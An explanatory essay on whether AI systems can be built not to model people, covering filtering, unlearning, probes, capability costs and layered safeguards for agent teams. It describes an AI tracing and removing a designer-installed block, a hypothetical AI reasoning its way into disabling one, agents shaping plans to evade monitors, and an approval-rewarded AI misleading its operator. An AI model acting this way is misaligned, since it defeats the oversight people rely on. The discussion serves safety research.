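An AI that designs alloys does not need to model people, but it may learn to do so anyway, because training that rewards good predictions also rewards using the traces that people leave in its data. Preventing this would take an epistemic exclusion, a limit on how the AI models some part of reality. Yudkowsky noted in *Epistemic exclusion* (2015) that nobody had yet investigated how to build one that would survive the AI's changes to itself.

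### Why a fact is hard to leave out

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except what is in your basement. This is difficult because most facts are linked to many others. Suppose the basement contains a freezer. It adds to the electricity bill, it hums under the kitchen floor, and someone brings frozen peas up from it in January. An AI that has to predict the bill, the hum and the peas will do best by inventing an unnamed thing that uses 100 watts, hums and supplies peas. That invention works like a model of the basement, even if it technically isn't one.

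Yudkowsky's other example of this problem is an excellent mathematician that never knows or cares whether 333 is a prime number. A number is divisible by 9 if its digits add up to a multiple of 9, as those of 333 do, so the mathematician would have to ignore this rule whenever it saw 333. Multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) would also show it a factor of 333 by accident. If someone asked how many primes there are up to 332 and then up to 333, it would answer 67 both times, which implies that 333 is not prime. A designer could block each of these ways of finding out, but there are always more, and blocking enough of them would ruin the mathematician's arithmetic.

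In the furnace example, the drop in prediction error measures the pressure to build a substitute. Suppose the designers have forbidden the genie to model the operator. Pressing the stop button lowers the furnace's final temperature by 80 °C, and other factors make it vary with a standard deviation of 10 °C. As before, the operator presses the button in 6% of runs. She presses it half the time after a red alarm and about 1% of the time otherwise. A genie that knows only the 6% has an average squared error of about 461. If it learns to expect a "cooling event" after a red alarm, the error falls by 30%, to about 323. What it has learned is the same table of stimulus and response, even though the term "cooling event" doesn't refer to a person.

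Yudkowsky saw that the problem could be relaxed, because people who want an exclusion usually have a practical reason for it and a good enough exclusion may do. It need not combine perfect predictions of everything else with total ignorance of the forbidden part. For example, the furnace's designers could score the genie only on runs in which nobody pressed the button, so that it would gain nothing by predicting the person who might press it. This works because the console records every press, whereas no such record separates the human part of a nickel price from the rest.

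### A detector for thoughts about people

A genie that routes problems about minds to approved models needs a detector that recognizes the cooling event as a problem about the operator. A detector that looks for words such as "operator" or "crew" would miss it, while one that looks for any statistical connection with the operator's decisions would catch it but also flag the thermometer. Engineers could train a detector on other AIs' internal activity as they solve puzzles about people's beliefs. That detector might work well on stories about Maxi and his chocolate but miss a single number that rises after a red alarm.

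Routing also favors versions of the genie whose human models escape detection, if training rewards accuracy while the detector is running. The genie's error is 461 when the detector catches the problem and sends it to a base rate, but 323 when the detector misses it. Designers could avoid this by adding the detector after training, but by then the human models have formed and the detector has to find them all.

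### Training on science alone

It may be easier to train the AI without any data about people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one version of this, called STEM AI, in which developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which let people inspect a model's internal activity, to make sure that it isn't thinking about anything outside these subjects.

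| Question | Hubinger's answer for STEM AI |
|---|---|
| Would people like a model that did as well as possible on the training objective? | Probably not, because the best such models would tend to adopt goals that put them at odds with people |
| Would training produce a model that is safe in practice? | Unclear, but the lack of human models could make this much easier |
| Could a leading team afford to train it? | It depends on how hard science is for machine learning compared with areas such as language |
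| Would it do the work people want from advanced AI? | Only in science, though that includes protein folding and nanotechnology |

A model that considers only things inside the sandbox could still create another model that considers things outside it. For example, the alloy genie might write a search program to find promising compositions, and that program might learn what the operator tends to accept. Hubinger thought developers could address this by preventing the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or by making sure that any such search ignores the later consequences of its output. He hoped that either remedy would be easier to enforce in an AI without human models, since an AI that models agents may be more likely to become an agent itself.

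Hubinger also argued that STEM AI, unlike the other ten proposals, couldn't help with alignment research. Its safety comes from not thinking about people, which rules out thinking about how to align AIs with them. It might therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no safer. He suggested using it to develop technologies that could help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, but was unsure that this would work. Whole-brain emulation would be an odd task for a behaviorist genie, because it requires modeling a brain in full detail. Hubinger's claim about alignment research is slightly too strong, because an AI that knows nothing about people could still prove a theorem they had stated about when a training method is stable.

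Even a model that trains only on science can pick up facts about people, for instance that examiners like round-number answers. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests training in virtual worlds that a program generates, where an AI seems much less likely to develop human models than it would from human text and video. Kumar and Garrabrant also thought that some safety methods built around human feedback might work if a purely algorithmic system supplied the feedback instead. But a generated world has only the physics its programmers gave it, so a genie working on alloys will eventually need measurements from real furnaces, and those could carry information about the people who run them.

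### Hiding facts about people

In 2021, Christiano considered whether designers could hide facts about people from an AI. He worried that an AI meant to answer questions honestly might instead learn to predict what a person would say. If it knew too little about people to predict their answers, honesty might be easier to learn.

He doubted that this would work, because the things people make reveal how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Suppose the genie sees only a foundry's inspection records. Inspectors report half as many cracks in the last hour of a shift as in any other hour, yet castings from that hour break in service more often. The genie can work out that inspection is weakest then, even if it has read nothing about tiredness. An AI that predicts people's answers can use all of this knowledge, while one that gives honest answers may have no use for it, so a leak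 could push training toward the AI that predicts. Christiano thought a moderate leak might be harmless, but it would make him quite uncomfortable.

Hiding also fails to stop the AI from gaming the questions in another way, by learning to translate its own picture of the world into the one people have. The questions and answers in its training already contain enough information for that. This matters less for a genie that is rewarded for the strength of test bars and rarely has to explain anything.

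Christiano's broader objection was to security through obscurity, in which safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a learner that keeps improving. Cryptographers also rely on secrets, but they can choose a longer key when computers get faster, whereas nobody can make the facts about people harder to guess. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people, though he would reconsider hiding information if those methods proved unworkable.

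### Filtering and unlearning

Developers of language models already keep some facts from their models by removing text on dangerous subjects before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of key terms to flag about 8% of the documents. In the stronger version of the filter, they removed all of these. In the weaker version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents for the last part of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

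The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject but matched an unfiltered model on everything else. They also resisted attempts to teach them the subject through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen texts. They withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this training, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand.

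The filtered models could still use the forbidden knowledge when a passage in their prompt contained it. This is a serious weakness for a genie, because its designers may keep every psychology book out of its training, but a supplier could still send it a sales manual that describes how buyers think. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on a forbidden subject, stopped models from using such passages. But no defense survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with a passage to read.

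O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on documents containing false biology. The equivalent for a genie would be false psychology. The false documents worked no better than filtering alone, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspected that the documents had made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well on the tests.

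A filter can also work on single words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical tokens and tried to keep the biology around them. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents filtered instead, the fraction was only about one-thirtieth. A designer could cut "the crew distrusted the new ladle" from a casting report and keep the temperatures. Replacing the words with a blank would be safer than leaving them visible and only stopping the model from learning to predict them, since a model can form some understanding of words that it only reads.

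Even small amounts of text that a filter misses may matter a great deal. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Still, their own filters worked well even with imperfect labels, as long as the filters removed more text to make up for the mistakes.

Other experiments have measured how easily removed abilities return. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models got worse at viral proteins and hardly changed on others, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression, adjusting the model between ordinary training steps to make it worse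 at the unwanted subject.

| Method | What the researchers removed | What it took to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | Various kinds of dangerous knowledge | Several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer |
| Filtering documents | Dangerous biology, from models with 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 10,000 steps |
| Filtering proteins | Viral proteins, from models with up to 3 billion parameters | At most about $80 of computing |
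| Filtering with suppression | Medicine, from a model with 1 billion parameters | Over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone |

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. Good text on a rare and dangerous subject can be expensive, but text about people is everywhere, and the genie may collect it as it works. Nobody has measured how much text a model would need to relearn how people think. If that also took 300 million tokens, an operator who typed 2,000 tokens a day would need about 400 years to supply them, while the email of a company with 500 staff, at 10,000 tokens each per day, would be enough in 60 days.

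All these experiments removed subjects that take up a small part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness. Reasoning about minds is a skill, which fits neither category, and a model can pick it up from novels, emails, news reports and almost anything else people write. A filter for it would therefore have to remove far more than 8% of documents.

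### Whether social reasoning comes apart from the rest

How much a designer would lose by removing that text depends on whether scientific ability needs it too. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly different kinds of training text influenced the answers that OLMo3-7B, an open model, gave on tests of social and scientific reasoning. They sorted documents by topic and format into 576 categories and found that the two kinds of reasoning drew on distinct parts of the data. Ai2, which makes the model, reports in its article *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) that social reasoning relied unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads, while scientific reasoning relied more on technical documents and science writing.

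The researchers then made the model unlearn the literature that had influenced its social reasoning most. Its social score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This supports the estimates, although unlearning some documents is a much weaker test than training a model without them.

Knowledge of social science looked more like scientific knowledge and reasoning than like social reasoning, so a filter that removed psychology textbooks and kept novels would fail to remove the model's social reasoning. Text rich in dialogue influenced both kinds of reasoning more than it influenced factual knowledge. Ai2 suggests that such text may help models reason in general, in which case removing it could make the genie worse at working on alloys. The useful categories also differed between model families, so designers would have to identify them again for each one.

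Capable models also seem to keep social and physical reasoning partly separate. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they disrupted the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most and tested the model on the other tasks. Disrupting the neurons for one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on tasks of other kinds. For physical reasoning, the figures were 16.0% and 4.1%.

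Performance on the social tasks fell by only 7.9%, so most of the model's social reasoning survived. Performance elsewhere fell by 2.0%, which would be acceptable if the result were a genie without social reasoning. Disrupting more neurons might remove more of this ability, but with more damage to others. These results don't conflict with the finding of Tsvilodub and colleagues that theory of mind may share mechanisms with pragmatics, because the language tasks here tested grammar and word meanings rather than pragmatic skills such as understanding hints.

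Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, seemed to find a much smaller target. They looked for the parameters that most affected a model's answers on false-belief stories, and left out those that mattered most for predicting ordinary text. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters was enough to harm its performance. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on one kind of false-belief question fell from 66% to 32%, and on another from 48% to 20%. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

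Altering these parameters damaged more than theory of mind. The altered models also became worse at repeating a text accurately, and most of them did worse on a broad test of knowledge and language understanding. The sensitive parameters affect how a model keeps track of the positions of words. A model that loses track of word order in a story will make mistakes about who saw the chocolate move, whether or not it can reason about beliefs, so the result does not show that these parameters are a switch for theory of mind. Jamba, which handles word order differently, had no such set of parameters, and its average score rose slightly after the same treatment. Petrova (2025), in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, adds that the study focused on false-belief tasks, so other social skills, such as detecting irony, may work differently.

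Designers might also try to train a model out of treating things as minds. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of a related kind of training in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*. Safety training makes chat models less willing to say that they are conscious. Kim and colleagues reversed its effects in three small models by removing the internal signal that makes them refuse harmful requests. The models then attributed much more of a mind to themselves, to chatbots and to animals, with ratings for chatbots rising by about 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Their scores on three theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly.

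So safety training changed what the models said about minds without weakening their ability to reason about them. The training was about AIs and other nonhuman things, and ratings for people barely moved, so nobody has yet tested what happens when a model learns to deny that people have minds. But the result would probably be the same. A genie could learn to describe its operator as a source of button presses and still be very good at predicting what she believes.

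### How to verify that a model is absent

What a genie says about people is no guide to whether it models them, so its designers would have to examine its internal activity. One idea is to train the genie against a second program, an interrogator, which uses that activity to try to answer questions about people. Training adjusts the genie until the interrogator fails.

This works only if the interrogator doesn't already know the answers. Suppose it has learned ordinary psychology and gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right when it reads the genie. If it does just as well when it reads random numbers, designers can't learn anything about the genie from its score. They can solve this for facts about the operator by varying the operator from copy to copy. For facts about people in general, they would have to repeat the genie's training in worlds where people are different.

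Developers could limit what the interrogator learns by giving it little time or computing power. But a weak interrogator, like any probe, can miss facts that the genie stores in a form it doesn't detect, and training would favor such forms because they let the genie pass without losing accuracy.

Research on filtering suggests a different test: measuring how fast the genie relearns to model people. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that it really lacks an ability. A designer could fine-tune a copy of the genie on stories about people and count the tokens it needs to reach a given score. If it needed 2 million tokens and a comparable model that had never been trained on human data needed 300 million, the genie had probably kept most of the ability and only stopped showing it. Designers can use this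 test without knowing in advance what form the knowledge takes.

The test also has weaknesses. Every real dataset contains some information about people, so the comparison model is hard to build. A genie that is very good at science may learn psychology quickly, even if it knew none before, because it learns everything quickly. A test can also give a false alarm. Under one kind of attack, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models seemed to recover knowledge that had been removed from their training data when answering multiple-choice questions, but not when completing sentences. The researchers guessed that the models had learned general tricks for multiple choice.

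### Whether the AI would keep the restriction

A genie that passes every test may still develop a human model afterward if it keeps learning from its work, because the traces of people in that work will go on improving its predictions. Freezing its parameters would help, although models with frozen parameters can still use what they read, as the filtered models did with their passages. Designers could also clear its memory after each order. If they can't freeze its parameters, they could repeat the relearning test on a fresh copy every few months.

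An AI that can redesign itself is harder to restrain. If it looks for the causes of its own errors, it will notice that its temperature forecasts go wrong in the same 6% of runs, and it may trace the problem to a block its designers installed. An AI that optimizes for accurate forecasts would treat the block as a defect. It could remove the block, or leave it in place and build an assistant without one.

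*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* gives a stranger reason why an AI might remove a block. The essay describes a hypothetical AI that does one limited task, cares about people, and has a block against thinking about distant superintelligences.

1. The AI reads a science fiction novella in which hackers chase a criminal whose slow replies suggest that he is somewhere beyond Earth.
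2. It realizes that it can't take for granted that its creators are who they appear to be.
3. When it tries to consider whether distant minds might be deceiving it, it runs into the block.
4. The block looks like a well-meant safeguard. But a hostile mind that had already taken control would also want such a block, and would pretend to be the creators.
5. Because the AI cares about its real creators, it feels obliged to rule this out, so it removes the block.

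The essay concludes that exclusions are probably "metastable", meaning they hold until something disturbs them. It recommends making the AI's defenses against such minds trustworthy instead, but offers no method for doing so. It also acknowledges that one scenario is weak evidence for a general claim.

The argument is good against a block that stops a thought halfway, since an AI can notice a thought it keeps failing to finish. It has less force if the subject never comes up. The essay considers keeping fiction away from the AI, but objects that an AI with so little to read wouldn't teach us much about aligning more general ones. That is a fair objection to using the AI as practice for aligning others, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants it to design an alloy.

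The fifth step also depends on what the AI cares about. An AI with broad concern for people has a reason to check who is giving it orders, but a genie that cares only about its test bars does not. A genie that accepts correction could report the block to its operator and leave it alone. This also applies to a block on modeling the operator herself. The genie would need at least a crude idea of a rival with a motive to suspect that a rival planted the block, and its designers can leave that idea out of the approved class. None of this stops a genie from removing the block merely to improve its forecasts.

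Arbital's family of known-algorithm designs avoids the problem by giving the AI no way to change itself. Under Yudkowsky's definition, an AI that can change itself should not want to model the forbidden part, which is better than only being blocked from modeling it. An AI with this aversion would protect the restriction as it protects its other aims, and would build the same aversion into its assistants. But it would avoid only what it recognized as modeling a person. If its idea of a human model doesn't include the cooling event, it will keep it and believe that it has obeyed.

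## What the restriction costs in capability

Even if designers built an alloy genie that knew almost nothing about people, a foundry could instead choose an ordinary AI that designs alloys and also answers customers' emails. Christiano doubted that anyone would choose the genie, or that choosing it would improve safety much.

### Christiano's two objections

In his comment on Arbital, Christiano allowed that the behaviorist genie might become relevant one day. But he thought people would accept such a loss of effectiveness only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed, and if either the world had become very well coordinated or a very well-coordinated group had taken it over. Without coordination, a developer who accepted the restriction would presumably lose to one who didn't.

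His other objection was that if developers lose control of an AI once it thinks about people, the AI must have a deeper fault. An alloy genie that would deceive its operator if it knew how might also poison a river to get more nickel. The restriction could also hide the fault. A developer who catches an AI lying to a tester learns that something is wrong with its aims, but an AI that can't model the tester may never reveal the problem this way. Developers could look for the fault by training a small copy without the restriction and checking whether it lies, though a small copy may behave better than a large one.

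This second objection has little bearing on mindcrime, which a perfectly obedient AI could commit while carrying out an order for an accurate forecast.

An AI rewarded for its operator's approval also fits the description Christiano found hard to imagine. It may do excellent work as long as making good alloys is the only way it knows to win approval, but it could start to mislead the operator once it can predict what she overlooks. Christiano could answer that rewarding approval is the underlying problem, and that developers should reward the strength of test bars instead. That works for alloys, but many tasks have no comparable test.

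### A second layer of defense

Developers can also use the restriction as a backup for other safeguards, instead of relying on it alone to keep an unsafe AI from causing harm. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes layered safeguards for a team of 1,000 AI agents at Anthropic. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no internet access, a classifier checked every command before it ran, and a monitor reviewed every action offline. Martin's reason for using several layers is that no single one is enough to contain a team of agents.

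These layers limit or monitor what the agents do, whereas a ban on human models would limit what the agents can plan. If the existing layers miss 10 of every 1,000 harmful plans, and the ban independently prevents half of all such plans, 5 get through. The ban adds nothing if it prevents only plans that the monitor would have caught. It could reduce the number by more than half if it also makes the monitor more reliable, since an agent that can't predict its monitor can't shape a plan to get past it.

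When the restriction is used this way, Christiano's second objection largely doesn't apply. His first still does, because developers will be tempted to drop a layer that makes their AI much less useful.

### A loss confined to social tasks

The restriction should have little effect on a genie's ability to design an alloy but make it much worse at negotiating a contract. Most projects involve both kinds of work. For example, a project might take people 100 days, with 90 spent on technical work and 10 on dealing with customers, suppliers and officials.

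| Speed of the AI compared with people | Unrestricted AI does everything | Genie does the technical work, people do the rest | Genie does the technical work, a weaker language model does the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 10 days | 19 days | 10 days |
| 100 times as fast | 1 day | 10.9 days | 1.9 days |

Without the language model, the restriction makes the project about twice as slow when AI is 10 times as fast as people, and about eleven times as slow when AI is 100 times as fast. The slowdown can therefore become very large as AI improves, even though the restriction affects only a tenth of the work. In the last column, the weaker language model does the social work 10 times as fast as people, which recovers most of the lost time. It models people, but it isn't the most capable AI in the company, and its developers would have to keep its information from reaching the genie.

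Some current products depend almost entirely on modeling people. Recommender systems predict what each viewer will watch, and advertising systems predict who will click. Companion apps, tutors and sales agents have to keep track of what someone feels, knows or wants. Many chat assistants remember their users' preferences between conversations. Coding assistants can test a program without modeling anyone, but they often have to infer what a programmer wants from incomplete instructions.

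A company that depends on such products for its income would have to give them up to adopt the restriction, but one that sells materials or drugs could adopt it for much of its research. Christiano's first objection is therefore weaker for the second company, provided that the restricted AI is about as good at science.

### Systems that learned little or nothing from human writing

Several well-known systems had no need of a human model, and they differ enormously in how much they learned from people.

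| System | What it learned from people | Whether its task needs a model of people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | The rules of each game, but no human games | No |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | About 170,000 protein structures measured in laboratories, plus protein sequences | No |
| Cicero (2022) | Ordinary text and about 40,000 human games of Diplomacy | Yes |
| AlphaProof (2024) | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, 300,000 steps from human proofs and 1 million problems | No |
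| The Claude model that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem (2026) | A general model's training text, probably many trillions of tokens | No |

AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning from about 30 million positions in human games. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It reached superhuman strength even though it plans as if its opponent plays the way it does, which is a very crude model of another mind.

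Self-play worked less well in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent without human data for a version of the game that allows no messages. Its strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games, and the researchers concluded that self-play alone might not be enough. Facebook's parent company, Meta, built Cicero for the full game and trained it on human games and messages. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game in an online league. A genie would probably also struggle at tasks where success depends on what other people expect.

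AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins from data that contain nothing about what anyone thinks. The closest real relative of the alloy genie is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system from 2023 that learned from the calculated energies of crystals and predicted about 380,000 new stable ones. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined some of them and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. GNoME had learned to predict which crystals would be stable, but a stable crystal isn't necessarily useful. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues similarly that a system that solved atomically precise manufacturing wouldn't obviously lead to a better future if nobody knew how to direct it toward what people value.

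AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, couldn't start from rules alone. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that mathematics has no equivalent of a board game's starting position, from which self-play can reach every other position. AlphaProof therefore needed a huge supply of problems. A language model based on Gemini translated about a million prose problems into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, and Lean checked the result, so even a mistranslated problem was useful practice.

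The translator had learned a great deal about people, but it passed only formal statements to the prover. The prover also learned directly from code and mathematical text, a stage that Hubert and colleagues call an essential foundation. Such text reveals something about the people who wrote it, though much less than novels or emails do. The prover also learned from far less text than general models do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as the prover.

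At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it reached a silver-medal score after several days of computation.

### General models in mathematics and science

Later provers did better. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, but it used informal reasoning as well as formal search.

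In September 2026, dozens of agents running on a general-purpose research model completed a much larger task. They wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher gave the agents only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon, but they also had a human proof to follow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has been formalizing a more modern proof, identifies it in Xena's *FLT* (2026) as a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor.

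Filling in the steps that a human proof skips takes mathematical skill more than insight into the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky's restriction also covers the minds of other AIs, so it could limit teamwork, which might require agents to understand one another. The agents' early attempts failed when they lost track of the project and stopped collaborating well. The remedy was Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph of statements that showed them what to prove next. A genie made of many agents could use the same remedy.

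In November, the 1,000 agents that Martin describes reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without that platform or a researcher's guidance. They claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. They used a third as many output tokens as the first attempt, and their proof was one-seventh as long. But they had a newer model and started with 47 lemmas proved in the first attempt, so the gain doesn't show how much the database helped.

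The same family of models is also strong outside mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. A behaviorist genie is supposed to excel at this sort of work, but a developer choosing an AI for it in late 2026 would have good reason to pick one trained on human writing.

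Kumar and Garrabrant anticipated this cost in 2019. They suggested that modeling people might give the best performance even on clearly specified tasks, because developers may want to reproduce parts of human thinking that are hard to separate from human preferences.

### What the comparison can't settle

General models lead partly because developers have invested so much in them. AlphaProof's prover had only 3 billion parameters, and its main training took the equivalent of about 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. Nobody knows what a specialized prover could do with the budget of a leading general model.

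It is also unclear which human writing helps. Training on text about people may improve general reasoning, and the influence of dialogue on OLMo 3's scientific answers is tentative evidence for this. Or general models may benefit mainly from the technical text in their training, in which case a developer could remove much of the rest with little loss of capability.

Settling how much the restriction reduces capability would take a general reasoning model of frontier size trained only on non-social data, and no developer appears to have published one. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, is a partial exception. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. But its training used only about a tenth of the computing power that outside estimates give for GPT-4, released in 2023, and it models genomes, so it can't carry out a request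 such as designing an alloy.

Ineffable Intelligence, a startup run by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, may provide better evidence. It wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing AIs (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). It plans to use reinforcement learning to create "superlearners" (Adshead 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). Success would show that an AI can become very capable without imitating human text. But a superlearner could still learn to model people if its training world contained them.

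### Whether the idea deserves research

In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah expected an AI to learn general reasoning far more easily from people than through something like evolution, and the record since then supports him. If he is right, the idea of a behaviorist genie matters mainly if developers can do without the most useful systems. Shah preferred to improve the path AI was already on, and to back a plan that was likely to work and could halve the risk.

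Garrabrant thought that safety researchers had pushed AI toward human models, since earlier developers had just tried to solve problems. Shah replied that developers would have adopted human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing a reward by hand. Garrabrant conceded that this was probably right.

A participant in the discussion that followed observed that methods like self-play suit problems that a computer with unlimited processing power could solve by trying everything. Go and many equations are examples. Garrabrant hoped that researchers could turn more of science into such problems, but he didn't know how to get from there to something like reliable brain scanning.

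Garrabrant's case for the research rested on three claims: that developers could build a general AI that only solves physics problems, that this might be safer, and that such an AI might be enough to save the world. If each claim had a 30% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about 3%. Garrabrant gave no figures himself, but he thought the combination was likely enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each claim. They disagreed far more about how well the alternative would work.

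An approach that is unlikely to succeed can still be worth working on if few people are pursuing it. According to *Thoughts on Human Models*, little safety research avoided human models in 2019, and most of what did was theoretical. Shah guesses that oversight is over a hundred times as likely to succeed, but it doesn't follow that the next researcher should work on oversight. Suppose that each doubling of the researchers on an approach adds a fixed amount to its chance of success, and that this amount is 100 times as large for oversight. If oversight already has 100 times as many researchers, one more would do equal good on either approach.

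Some of this research would be useful even if nobody built a behaviorist genie. Kumar and Garrabrant's examples include ways to interrupt AIs safely, measure their side effects, and contain them securely, all of which are also needed for ordinary AIs that model their users.
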